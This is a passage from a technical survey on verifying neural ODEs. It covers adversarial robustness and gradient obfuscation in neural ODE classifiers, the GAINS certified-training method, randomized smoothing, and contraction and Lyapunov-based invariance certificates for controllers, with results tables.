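where F describes the machine, u is the neural controller, B says how the controller acts on the state, ε is a disturbance and δ is the time step. With F and ε set to zero and B to the identity matrix, this is x + δ u(x), an Euler step of a neural ODE with vector field u. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, keeps relations between time steps and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. It is therefore a candidate for verifying neural ODEs that run with Euler's method, though a proof would cover only the solver's output.

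In 2018, Musau and Johnson proposed a set of continuous-time recurrent networks as benchmarks at the ARCH workshop. The fixed-point attractor comes from that set. Later papers have reused the attractor, along with the spiral, the cart-pole and the MNIST classifiers, but the settings change each time. For example, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analyzed the nonlinear spiral up to time 10, while Sayed and colleagues stopped at time 1.

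As of October 2026, there appears to be no shared benchmark, with fixed models, initial sets, horizons and properties, on which all the main neural ODE tools report results. VNN-COMP's scoring would suit one well. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, whatever shape of set it uses, so there would be no need to compare balls with boxes. A tool whose enclosure was too small would lose points whenever this led to a false proof that somebody could refute.

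## Can neural ODE classifiers be trained and certified to resist perturbations?

Researchers measure a classifier's robustness in two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack searches the allowed perturbations for one that changes the label. It can overstate robustness, because a better attack might succeed. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, which can be an underestimate because the bounds used in the proof may be too loose. The first claims that neural ODEs resist perturbations relied entirely on attacks.

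### Are neural ODEs naturally robust?

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of about the same size. When trained only on clean images, the neural ODEs were more accurate under FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, changes of up to 5/255 of the pixel range left the neural ODE with 43.0% accuracy and the convolutional network with 13.7%. After training that included noisy images, and against a stronger attack, the neural ODE led by 64.7% to 32.9% on MNIST but only by 29.8% to 28.6% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

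Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that trajectories never cross, but this does not limit how much the output can change. In one dimension, the trajectory from a slightly perturbed input has to stay between its neighbours, but the neighbours can move apart. Under dx/dt = 5x, for example, a perturbation of 0.01 grows to about 1.48 by time 1. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory can also go around its neighbours.

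*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) partly attributes the robustness of neural ODEs to the error control in adaptive solvers. This explanation also fails, because the tolerance is meant to limit the difference between the solver's output and the exact flow for one input, while an attacker exploits the difference between the outputs for two inputs.

### How adaptive steps hide gradients

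Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual strong attack, computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has moved too far back within the allowed range, and repeats. If the gradient is misleading, a problem called gradient obfuscation or gradient masking, the attack can fail even though a harmful perturbation exists.

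The simple adaptive solver for dx/dt = −5x shows how PGD can miss an adversarial input. The solver returns exactly 0 for x from 0 to 0.08, and x/4 just above that. Suppose a classifier changes its label when the output exceeds 0.01, the input is 0.07, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.02. The gradient at 0.07 is zero, so PGD started there never moves. But the input 0.085 gives an output of about 0.021, which changes the label, and trying a few random inputs within the attacker's range would reveal this.

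Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found evidence of this effect in their own models. They replaced the first layer of a small ResNet with an ODE block they had designed for stability. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model kept 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with changes of up to 0.031. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here and below.) A ResNet of the same design kept only 45.24%, even after adversarial training, which uses attacked images.

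They then repeated the experiment on a larger network with other solvers. With the adaptive solver dopri5 and a tolerance of 0.1, accuracy was 71.20% after 20 PGD iterations and 63.20% after 1,000. With Euler's method or RK4 and a fixed step of 1, accuracy was 0%. Neural ODEs without the stabilised design showed the same pattern. The attack also changed the adaptive solver's steps. In one case, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 attack iterations, and at a tighter tolerance the solver added a step.

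Finally, Huang and colleagues tried two attacks that depend less on these gradients. The CW attack uses a different loss with more reliable gradients, and SPSA estimates a direction from the model's outputs at random nearby points, without using gradients. The model that had kept 62.35% accuracy under PGD fell to 0% under CW and 11.68% under SPSA, while the adversarially trained ResNet kept 39.77% under CW and 65.97% under SPSA.

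These last results are the strongest evidence for obfuscation because they come from the same model as the impressive PGD score. The solver comparison is weaker evidence because each solver was paired with a separately trained network, and the fixed-step networks may simply have been less robust. The paper's stability theorem doesn't guarantee robustness to any of these attacks, because it proves that a safe perturbation size exists without giving its value, and it requires a positive damping term that the experiments set to zero.

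Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1, so adaptive steps cannot explain their results. Some of the robustness they reported may be real, but it is limited. When Zeqiri and colleagues attacked a pretrained version of TisODE, Yan and colleagues' more robust variant, its accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.1% for changes of up to 0.1 to 55.5% for changes of up to 0.2. Attacks cannot establish how much of the remaining accuracy would survive a better attack.

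### A solver with a finite choice of steps

An ordinary adaptive solver can take infinitely many different step sequences. Zeqiri and colleagues' method, GAINS, avoids this by using a controlled adaptive solver, which can only keep its step size, multiply it by a fixed whole number α, or divide it by α.

Let δ be the solver's error estimate divided by the tolerance, so that δ = 1 is the largest acceptable value. The rule for a step of size h is:

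- if δ ≤ α^(−p), accept the step and use αh for the next one;
- if α^(−p) < δ ≤ 1, accept the step and keep h;
- if δ > 1, reject the step and try again with h/α.

The first threshold comes from assuming that δ is proportional to h^p. A step α times as long would then multiply δ by α^p, so the new δ stays at or below 1 only if the current δ is at most α^(-p). With α = 2 and p = 4, for example, the solver doubles its step only if δ is at most 1/16.

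An ordinary adaptive solver also chooses its first step size based on the input, which would allow infinitely many step sequences from the start. The controlled solver instead uses one fixed value at test time, a running average of the first step sizes from training.

The restriction slows the solver somewhat. With α = 2, the controlled solver takes at most twice as many steps as an ordinary one, if the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of 2 at a time. Zeqiri and colleagues call the differences in accuracy between the two solvers statistically insignificant, but they ran each setting only three times. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, standard training gave an average accuracy of 90.3% with the ordinary solver and 88.6% with the controlled one.

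### Merging the solver's paths

The number of possible step sequences is now finite, but it can still grow exponentially with the integration time. GAINS avoids following each sequence separately by building a graph. Each node is a pair (t, h) of a time and a step size, and it stores a box that contains every state the solver can have at that time and step size. Each arrow represents an accepted or rejected step.

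To process a node, GAINS runs one solver step on the whole box with interval arithmetic, which also gives an interval for δ. If this interval crosses a threshold, the solver's choice may differ between inputs, so GAINS adds an arrow for each possible choice. If the next node already exists, GAINS enlarges its box to cover the new states.

In Zeqiri and colleagues' example, the first step is 1/2, α is 2 and the end time is 1. At (0, 1/2), the interval for δ lies above the doubling threshold but includes values on both sides of 1, so the solver may accept the step and reach (1/2, 1/2), or reject it and go to (0, 1/4). At (0, 1/4), δ is certainly below 1, so the solver accepts the step but may or may not double the next one. The table shows these two nodes and one way the graph could continue.

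| Node (time, step) | Possible choices | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | accept or reject | (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | keep or double | (1/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/2) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | accept or reject | (3/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | keep or double | (1/2, 1/4) or (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | accept or reject | end or (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | accept | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | accept | end |

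If the solver accepts a step from (1/4, 1/2), it reaches time 3/4 and shortens its next step to 1/4 to avoid passing time 1.

The solver can reach the node (1/2, 1/2) with one step of 1/2 or two steps of 1/4. The numerical results differ slightly, and the node's box covers both. GAINS processes nodes in order of time, with larger step sizes first when times are equal. Every arrow leads to a later time or to a smaller step at the same time, so each box is complete before GAINS uses it.

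There are nine paths through this graph but only seven solver steps to bound. Without merging there would be 19, even if paths shared their common beginnings. The saving grows with the integration time T. If every time is a multiple of the smallest step h_min, the graph has at most

(T/h_min) · log(T/h_min)/log α

nodes. With the experiments' smallest step of 0.02, T = 1 and α = 2, that is fewer than 300.

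Zeqiri and colleagues bound the number of solver steps by a constant times T² log² T because they allow an arrow between every pair of nodes. But each node has at most three outgoing arrows, so the number of arrows grows only as T log T. The squared bound matters when GAINS traces linear bounds from every node back to the input.

Merging loses some precision. The enlarged box can contain states that no path reaches, and both branches keep the full box, including inputs for which the solver would take the other branch. Wide boxes also give wide intervals for δ, which can add arrows that no real input follows.

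### Combining linear bounds

GAINS also computes linear bounds with DeepPoly, which gives tighter results than boxes. Like CROWN, DeepPoly works backwards from the output, here following every arrow in the graph back from the end.

A node with two outgoing arrows then receives two upper bounds on the same output, one for each choice the solver might make. GAINS has to replace them with one linear bound that is valid in both cases. It uses the identity

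max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

and then relaxes the ReLU in the usual way. For lower bounds, it rewrites the minimum in a similar way.

Suppose the input x lies in [0, 1] and the two upper bounds are a = x and b = 0.5. Then b − a lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. On that interval, ReLU(y) is at most y/2 + 0.25, so the combined bound is

x + (0.5 − x)/2 + 0.25 = 0.5 + 0.5x.

This line equals the true maximum at x = 0 and x = 1, and no valid linear upper bound is lower at any point between them. A box would give the constant bound 1.

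With many inputs, the result is not always the tightest possible. Finding the tightest bound is a linear program with one constraint for each of the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional input box. Zeqiri and colleagues compared their shortcut with a commercial solver that used only some of the corners. The solver gave tighter bounds in up to 75 dimensions but took about 100,000 times as long. In higher dimensions, the shortcut was faster and gave tighter bounds. Speed matters because certifying one image can require several hundred of these combinations, in up to 512 dimensions.

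### Training for certification

The bounds are too loose for most networks unless training keeps them tight, so GAINS uses certified training. It computes interval bounds on the outputs for a whole box of perturbed inputs and penalises the worst loss those bounds allow. The training loss also includes the ordinary loss on the clean image and a small penalty on the width of the output bounds. The box starts at width zero and grows during training.

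Building the complete graph for every training image would take too long, so GAINS samples at most eight paths per image. Early in training, the sampled paths stay close to the solver's path for the clean image, and later they spread over the graph. The training loss may miss the worst case because the sample leaves out some paths. This does not weaken the final proof, because GAINS builds the complete graph for it.

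### Results on images

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers have two convolutional layers, a nonlinear ODE layer with 512 state coordinates, and an output layer. Zeqiri and colleagues tested them on the first 1,000 test images and averaged the results over three training runs. Each pair of percentages below gives the accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack, then the certified accuracy. The numbers after "Adversarial" and "GAINS" are the largest pixel changes used in training.

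| Data and training | Clean | Changes up to 0.1 | Up to 0.15 | Up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8 | 23.2 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.11 | 99.2 | 95.4 / 0 | 88.3 / 0 | 59.4 / 0 |
| MNIST, GAINS, 0.11 | 95.5 | 91.5 / 89.0 | 84.0 / 47.2 | 21.4 / 0.2 |
| MNIST, GAINS, 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 / 86.8 | 86.8 / 83.7 | 84.5 / 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 88.6 | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | not tested |
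| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial, 0.11 | 80.9 | 70.2 / 0 | 47.1 / 0 | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST, GAINS, 0.11 | 75.1 | 65.7 / 62.5 | 21.1 / 13.3 | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST, GAINS, 0.16 | 71.5 | 64.0 / 61.2 | 60.1 / 55.0 | not tested |

(The figure of 61.2% comes from a separate comparison that used the same training settings.)

A model with a certified accuracy of 0% may still have some robustness. For the adversarially trained MNIST model, the true robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1 lies between 0% and 95.4%, a range too wide to be of much use. For the first GAINS model, it lies between 89.0% and 91.5%. This narrow range is the main achievement, and it does not depend on whether the solver obscures the gradients used by the attack.

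Training for provable robustness raises the error rate on clean MNIST images from 1.2% with standard training to 4.5% with GAINS at a perturbation size of 0.11 and 8.2% at 0.22. Robustness also drops quickly for perturbations larger than those used in training. At 0.2, the GAINS model trained at 0.11 classified 21.4% of images correctly under attack, compared with 59.4% for the adversarially trained model.

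NNVODE's earlier MNIST proofs allowed changes of at most 2/255, or about 0.008, when every pixel could vary. A change of 0.1 is about 13 times as large. NNVODE's classifiers also had linear ODE layers, whereas the GAINS layer uses ReLU. However, NNVODE did not need certified training, and its proofs for the ODE layer apply to the exact flow at the end time.

GAINS certifies the map computed by the numerical solver, so its proofs hold only for dopri5 with the controlled step-size rule, the chosen tolerance and the fixed first step. Zeqiri and colleagues do not describe outward rounding, so the proofs also seem to assume real arithmetic.

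### Forecasts for patients

Zeqiri and colleagues also applied GAINS to PhysioNet, which contains 8,000 intensive care records. Each record covers up to 48 hours of irregular measurements of 35 quantities. The model predicts the last measurement without seeing the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. A separate ODE-based encoder reads the earlier measurements and produces the forecast's starting state.

A forecast has no label to preserve, so GAINS instead has to prove that no allowed perturbation raises the mean absolute error above 1.1 times its original value plus 0.01. Perturbation sizes are in standard deviations for most of the measured quantities. With standard training, the certified share was 0% in every setting, and the mean errors were 0.474, 0.499 and 0.512 for the three gaps. The table gives the results for GAINS.

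| Hours withheld | Perturbation in training | Mean error | Certified, 0.05 | Certified, 0.1 | Certified, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.511 | 93.0% | 60.4% | 24.2% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.576 | 99.8% | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.509 | 94.5% | 55.8% | 17.2% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 98.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.515 | 96.2% | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.537 | 99.1% | 89.4% | 50.5% |

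The certified shares need to be read with the mean errors, because the property only limits how much worse a forecast can get. A model that ignored the patient's data and always predicted the same values would be certified for every patient. In the 6-hour setting, training at 0.2 gave the highest certified shares but raised the mean error by 22%. The clean error rose most in this setting, even though this setting has the shortest gap. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that this is because the encoder has more measurements to process, and its bounds widen with each one.

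### Attacks on the solver's steps

A simpler verifier might follow only the steps that the solver takes for the clean image. To test whether this would be enough, Zeqiri and colleagues used a PGD attack to try to change the steps rather than the label, by pushing the error estimate in the first or second step over the nearest threshold.

With pixel changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, the attack changed the solver's path for 98.9% of images with standard training and 99.3% with adversarial training. GAINS reduced this to 73.4% when trained at 0.11 and 65.2% when trained at 0.22. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, the GAINS rates rose to 95.5% and 82.2%, respectively. All these rates are lower bounds, because the attack targeted only two steps and may have missed some path changes.

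A proof that covered only the clean image's path would therefore miss inputs that an attacker can easily find. But a different path may still lead to the same label. For the GAINS model trained at 0.11, the attack changed the solver's steps on 73.4% of images, and 89.0% of images had a certified label. These groups overlap on at least 62.4% of images, where an attacker could change the solver's steps but not the label.

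### Larger images and randomized smoothing

GAINS has one result on CIFAR-10, where the model had a clean accuracy of 60.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.1% for changes of up to 0.001. Zeqiri and colleagues present this as evidence that the method scales, and it does show that the computation is feasible on colour images. But it means little as a robustness result. The smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certified range around such an image contains no other 8-bit image.

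*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) used a Lyapunov condition on the continuous dynamics to certify 42.27% of CIFAR-10 test images against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.141. This set of perturbations is larger than the one in the GAINS result, because changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.001 gives a perturbation of length only 0.055.

A brief search up to October 2026 found no newer certified results for neural ODE image classifiers. Two papers from 2025 try to make these classifiers more robust, but they seem to measure accuracy rather than certify robustness. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* adds training penalties that encourage nearby trajectories to converge. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* reports 91.29% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 59.94% under PGD attacks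 with changes of up to 8/255.

The second paper's model kept 56.83% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack but 75.01% under BIM. BIM repeats the same kind of step many times, so it should normally reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM. The reversal could be due to the attack settings, but it is also a common sign of obfuscated gradients, which would be similar to the gradient problem described earlier.

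Randomized smoothing could avoid the problem of the solver's steps altogether. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a certificate that makes no assumption about the classifier's architecture. The method adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise and every other label has at most p_B, the result cannot change for perturbations shorter than

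R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. The formula holds even if an adaptive solver makes the underlying classifier discontinuous.

The certificate applies to the majority vote under noise, not to the original neural ODE. It is also statistical, because the method estimates the probabilities by sampling, and each sample requires solving the ODE again. Smoothing is also poorly suited to the perturbations that GAINS covers. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 2.8. With σ = 1, certifying against that perturbation would require the top label to have a probability of about 99.7% under noise whose standard deviation equals the full range from black to white.

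The same search found no published smoothing results for neural ODEs. The closest work is *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024), which applies smoothing to networks whose output is a fixed point of a repeated layer.

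## When can a stability certificate replace a flowpipe?

A stability certificate uses an inequality on the vector field that holds throughout a region or on its boundary. It does not require following a set of states through time and enclosing it at each step, and some certificates hold for all time.

### The logarithmic norm

Grönwall's factor e^(Lt) does not distinguish a field that pushes states apart from one that pulls them together. The logarithmic norm does. For a matrix A, it is the limit

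μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

To get a bound from it, take two trajectories x and y in a convex region and let e = x − y. Their velocities differ by g(x) − g(y) = Ae, where A is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between them. After a short time h, the difference is about (I + hA)e, so its length has grown by a factor of at most about 1 + hμ(A). The logarithmic norm of an average is never larger than the largest one that went into it. If μ is an upper bound for the Jacobian's logarithmic norm over the whole region, then

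‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(μt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

for as long as both trajectories stay in the region. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, give a short proof along these lines and point out that the rate can have either sign. If μ is negative, the field is contracting, and all trajectories in the region approach one another.

The idea is much older than neural ODEs. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo, 2021) traces it to work by Dahlquist and Lozinskii in 1958 on numerical methods for differential equations.

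The formula for μ depends on the norm. For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. For the maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute coordinate, μ(A) is the largest value of A_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |A_ij| over the rows i. Both formulas keep the signs of the diagonal entries, so for dx/dt = −5x, μ is −5 even though L is 5.

### A worked example

Take the field dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) with

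W = [[0.2, −0.3], [0.4, −0.5]].

Write s₁ and s₂ for the slopes of tanh at the two coordinates. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the Jacobian is

[[−1 + 0.2s₁, −0.3s₂], [0.4s₁, −1 − 0.5s₂]].

In the maximum norm, the first row gives −1 + 0.2s₁ + 0.3s₂, which is at most −0.5. The second gives −1 − 0.5s₂ + 0.4s₁, which is at most −0.6. So μ is at most −0.5 everywhere. The Lipschitz constant in the same norm is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, the sum of the absolute values in the second row.

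If the initial states lie within 0.1 of a centre, then the states at t = 2 lie within 0.1 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.037 of the centre's trajectory. Using L instead gives a bound of 0.1 × e^(3.8) ≈ 4.47, about 120 times as large.

With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations of extreme slopes, but Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, prove that for the maximum norm the worst case always occurs at one of two matrices, so only those two need checking. They also show that it is enough to bound μ wherever the Jacobian exists, so the analysis also covers activations with kinks, such as ReLU.

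A negative μ also bounds numerical error. If a computed path's velocity differs from the vector field by at most ε, the resulting distance from the true trajectory never exceeds ε/|μ|, however long the run. With ε = 0.001 and μ = −0.5, the bound is 0.002.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the distance between trajectories but does not locate them. Adding the constant vector (10, 0) to the field in the example leaves the Jacobian and μ unchanged, but the trajectories converge to a point near x₁ = 10 instead of the origin. A safety proof therefore also needs one trajectory, computed with a bound on its numerical error. The enclosure at each time is a ball around that trajectory.

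Knowing that central trajectory can also improve the rate. Harapanahalli and Coogan replace the straight line between two states with a path that changes one coordinate at a time. On the first piece of the path, the other coordinates keep their known central values, so the interval bounds on the changing coordinate's column of the Jacobian can be tighter. The resulting interval matrix is never wider than the usual one.

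Whether a contraction proof succeeds can depend on the choice of norm. In an example from Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, the linear field with matrix [[−1, −1], [2, −1]] has μ = −0.5 in the Euclidean norm but μ = 1 in the maximum norm. Rescaling the coordinates lowers the maximum-norm value to about 0.41 at best, which is still positive, so no rescaled maximum norm can be used to prove that this field contracts.

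A proof in one norm can also be weak in another. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

If we measure length as the larger of |x₁|/20 and |x₂|, then μ is −0.5 and all distances shrink. But the trajectory from (0, 0.1) reaches x₁ = 0.37 at time 1 before it decays, so in the ordinary maximum norm its distance from the origin nearly quadruples. Converting the certificate to that norm multiplies its bound by 20. This matters for image classifiers, where the specification usually fixes the norm of the perturbation.

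### Sets that no trajectory leaves

A forward invariant set, which no trajectory can leave, is often enough to prove safety. If the set contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for all time, whereas a flowpipe covers only a finite horizon.

Nagumo's theorem of 1942 reduces forward invariance to a condition on the boundary of the set. At every boundary point, the velocity must point into the set or along its edge. The interior does not need to be checked, because a trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the set.

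A Lyapunov function V is a convenient way to describe such a set. If the set contains all states with V(z) ≤ c, the condition is

∇V(z) · g(z) ≤ 0 wherever V(z) = c,

provided that the gradient ∇V is not zero there. The left side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. If V decreases everywhere, every set of this form is invariant. To prove that one particular set is invariant, it only has to be non-increasing on that set's boundary.

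In the worked example, every square centred at the origin is invariant. On the side x₁ = r, for instance, the velocity dx₁/dt is at most −r + 0.5 tanh(r), which is negative.

Squares do not work for every stable system. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give the example of an object with position x₁, velocity x₂ and a controller that sets the force u:

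dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u.

At the corner (1, 1) of a square, the position increases whatever the force is, so the trajectory leaves the square. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, adding the condition |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 cuts off two corners and leaves a hexagon that is invariant. On the side x₁ = 1, the velocity x₂ can no longer be positive. On x₂ = 1, dx₂/dt is at most −1, and on the new side x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum decreases at a rate of 2.

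An invariant set can also keep trajectories in a region where a contraction bound holds. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to x is −1 + 3x², which is at most −0.25 on [−0.5, 0.5] but positive when |x| exceeds about 0.58. The interval is invariant because the velocity is −0.375 at 0.5 and 0.375 at −0.5, so trajectories that start in it approach one another at an exponential rate of at least 0.25.

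Some safe systems have no useful invariant set. Under dx/dt = x, trajectories from [−0.1, 0.1] stay within [−0.28, 0.28] until time 1, which a flowpipe can prove. But every nonzero trajectory eventually leaves any bounded interval around zero, so no such interval is invariant. A flowpipe is the better choice for such a system, or for a classifier whose ODE layer only has to behave well until a fixed end time.

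### Checking infinitely many boundary points

A boundary contains infinitely many points, but a computer can evaluate the condition at only finitely many. One solution is to require a margin at each sampled point. Suppose V decreases at a rate of at least 0.1 at a sampled point, and this rate changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Then V cannot increase anywhere within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of that point. If these neighbourhoods cover the boundary, the condition holds everywhere on it.

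The samples here form a grid that provably leaves no gaps, so the result is a proof, whereas a statistical reach tube holds only at a given confidence level.

Bound propagation is usually tighter than using one Lipschitz constant for the whole region. A verifier such as CROWN computes an upper bound on ∇V · g over a small box around each sample. With both approaches, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the boundary.

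### FI-ODE on a segway

FI-ODE, the framework of Huang and colleagues, trains a neural ODE for such a certificate and then checks it. The training loss at a state z is

max{0, ∇V(z) · g(z) + κ},

where κ is the required margin (it may also depend on V). The loss is zero once V decreases fast enough. Training gradually concentrates on states that matter for the certificate, because spreading samples evenly over the state space wastes most of them.

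The main test was a planar segway whose state consisted of its tilt angle, speed and tilt rate. A small network controlled it, and V was a quadratic function trained together with the controller. The goal was to keep the state in the set V ≤ 0.15 even if each of the 11 physical constants was off by up to 2%.

Huang and colleagues used an adversarial attack to choose 1,000 starting states in the set. In the second test, the attack also chose the constants. The table shows the share of trajectories that stayed inside the set.

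| Controller | Correct constants | Worst constants found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear controller | 96.2% | 92.8% | no |
| Robust MBP, an earlier neural method | 94.3% | 93.6% | no |
| Ordinary training | 58.0% | 50.4% | no |
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2% | 52.6% | no |
| Lyapunov, boundary sampling | 100% | 68.9% | correct constants only |
| Lyapunov, adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | correct constants only |
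| Lyapunov, both | 100% | 100% | all constants within 2% |

The verifier succeeded in every case where the attack found no violation. In the other cases, the attack found trajectories that left the set, so the certificates are missing because the property was false, not because the verifier was weak.

Certification took 3.1 seconds with the correct constants and 3,285 seconds with uncertain ones. Most of the difference comes from having to grid the constants as well as the states, though the state grid was also finer. Going by the spacings that Huang and colleagues list, the grid of constants has 128 cells in a first pass and 1,024 in a second pass around the states that failed.

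### FI-ODE on images

The image classifier's unusual design makes the certificate possible. The image enters the vector field as a constant instead of setting the starting state, and every trajectory starts from the same state, in which all ten classes have a score of 0.1. The scores stay non-negative and sum to 1 because a final layer projects the velocity onto the set of velocities that preserve these constraints.

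The invariant set for an image consists of the states where the correct class has the highest score. If the vector field points into this set along its whole boundary, the classifier can never switch to a wrong label, whatever the end time. (The starting state is a ten-way tie on the boundary, so the condition has to hold strictly to guarantee that the correct class pulls ahead.)

Perturbing the image changes the vector field, and a perturbation of length at most ε shifts the rate of change of V by at most ε L_V L_g, where L_V and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of V and of the field with respect to the image. Huang and colleagues keep L_g at 1 by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length, and L_V is √2. So for ε = 0.141, a margin of 0.2 on the clean image covers every allowed perturbation.

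The table's percentages are out of all 10,000 test images. The last three rows show variants that Huang and colleagues trained for comparison, two of them based on LyaNet, an earlier method.

| Data and training | Perturbation length | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FI-ODE | 0.1 | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST, FI-ODE | 0.2 | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, FI-ODE | 0.141 | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |
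| CIFAR-10, LyaNet with limited Lipschitz constant | 0.141 | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| CIFAR-10, LyaNet with boundary sampling | 0.141 | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, no Lyapunov training | 0.141 | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |

Huang and colleagues claim the strongest overall certified robustness among ODE-based models. On MNIST with a perturbation size of 0.1, though, their table also lists 99% for Semi-MonDeq, a certificate for networks that output an equilibrium. That figure comes from only 100 images and has a lower confidence limit of 94%, so it is not enough to determine which method is better.

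With 41.3 million samples on the boundary, Lipschitz margins certified 33.46% of the CIFAR-10 images in 2.8 seconds, and CROWN certified 42.27% in 240 seconds. These times appear to be per image, in which case running CROWN on the whole test set would take about four weeks on one GPU. Halving the sampling density reduced the number of samples to 367,000, but Lipschitz margins then certified no images.

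All this is feasible because the state has only ten coordinates, one per class. Such a grid would be infeasible for 100 classes or for an ODE layer with hundreds of coordinates.

### Polytopes that need one evaluation

Harapanahalli and Coogan's polytope method avoids the grid by using an embedding system, a pair of equations that describes how the lower and upper corners of a box move. The method evaluates this system at the corners of a candidate box. If no coordinate of the lower corner is decreasing and no coordinate of the upper corner is increasing, the box is forward invariant. One evaluation is enough because the system's interval bounds cover every face of the box.

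To handle other polytopes, the method adds a coordinate for each extra pair of parallel sides. For the hexagon in the force example, the new state is y = (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂), and the hexagon becomes the part of a cube where y₃ = y₁ + y₂. The method uses such relations to shrink each face before it bounds the velocity. On the face y₁ = 1, for example, y₃ is at most 1, so y₂ = y₃ − y₁ is at most 0. If the method treated the cube as an ordinary box, it would fail because y₂ could be as large as 1 on that face, and the position would still increase.

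Because y has three coordinates and the state x has only two, x can be recovered from y in many ways. These agree on actual states but give different interval bounds. On the side x₁ + x₂ = 1, the standard choice, the pseudoinverse, gives a lower bound of 4/3 on the rate at which x₁ + x₂ decreases, while the true rate is 2. The training algorithm therefore adjusts the map from y to x together with the network's weights. It penalises any corner velocity with the wrong sign and stops once all the signs are right, which completes the certificate.

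On the same segway, with the same 2% uncertainty, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method trained in 11.4 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation, compared with the 2,758 seconds they list for FI-ODE. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it ran on a GPU, while Huang and colleagues report using a CPU for control. Harapanahalli and Coogan's certified polytope was also much smaller than FI-ODE's ellipsoid, with a volume of 0.00152 compared with 0.158, equivalent to shrinking each of the three dimensions by a factor of about 4.7. The polytope's shape was fixed in advance, while FI-ODE could adapt its ellipsoid during training.

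The second test was a line of vehicles that all used the same small network as a controller. Each vehicle's acceleration was uncertain by up to 10%.

| Vehicles | State coordinates | After adding coordinates | Setup, seconds | Training, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64.4 | 57.7 |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 | 170 |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 | 408 |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 | 1,040 |

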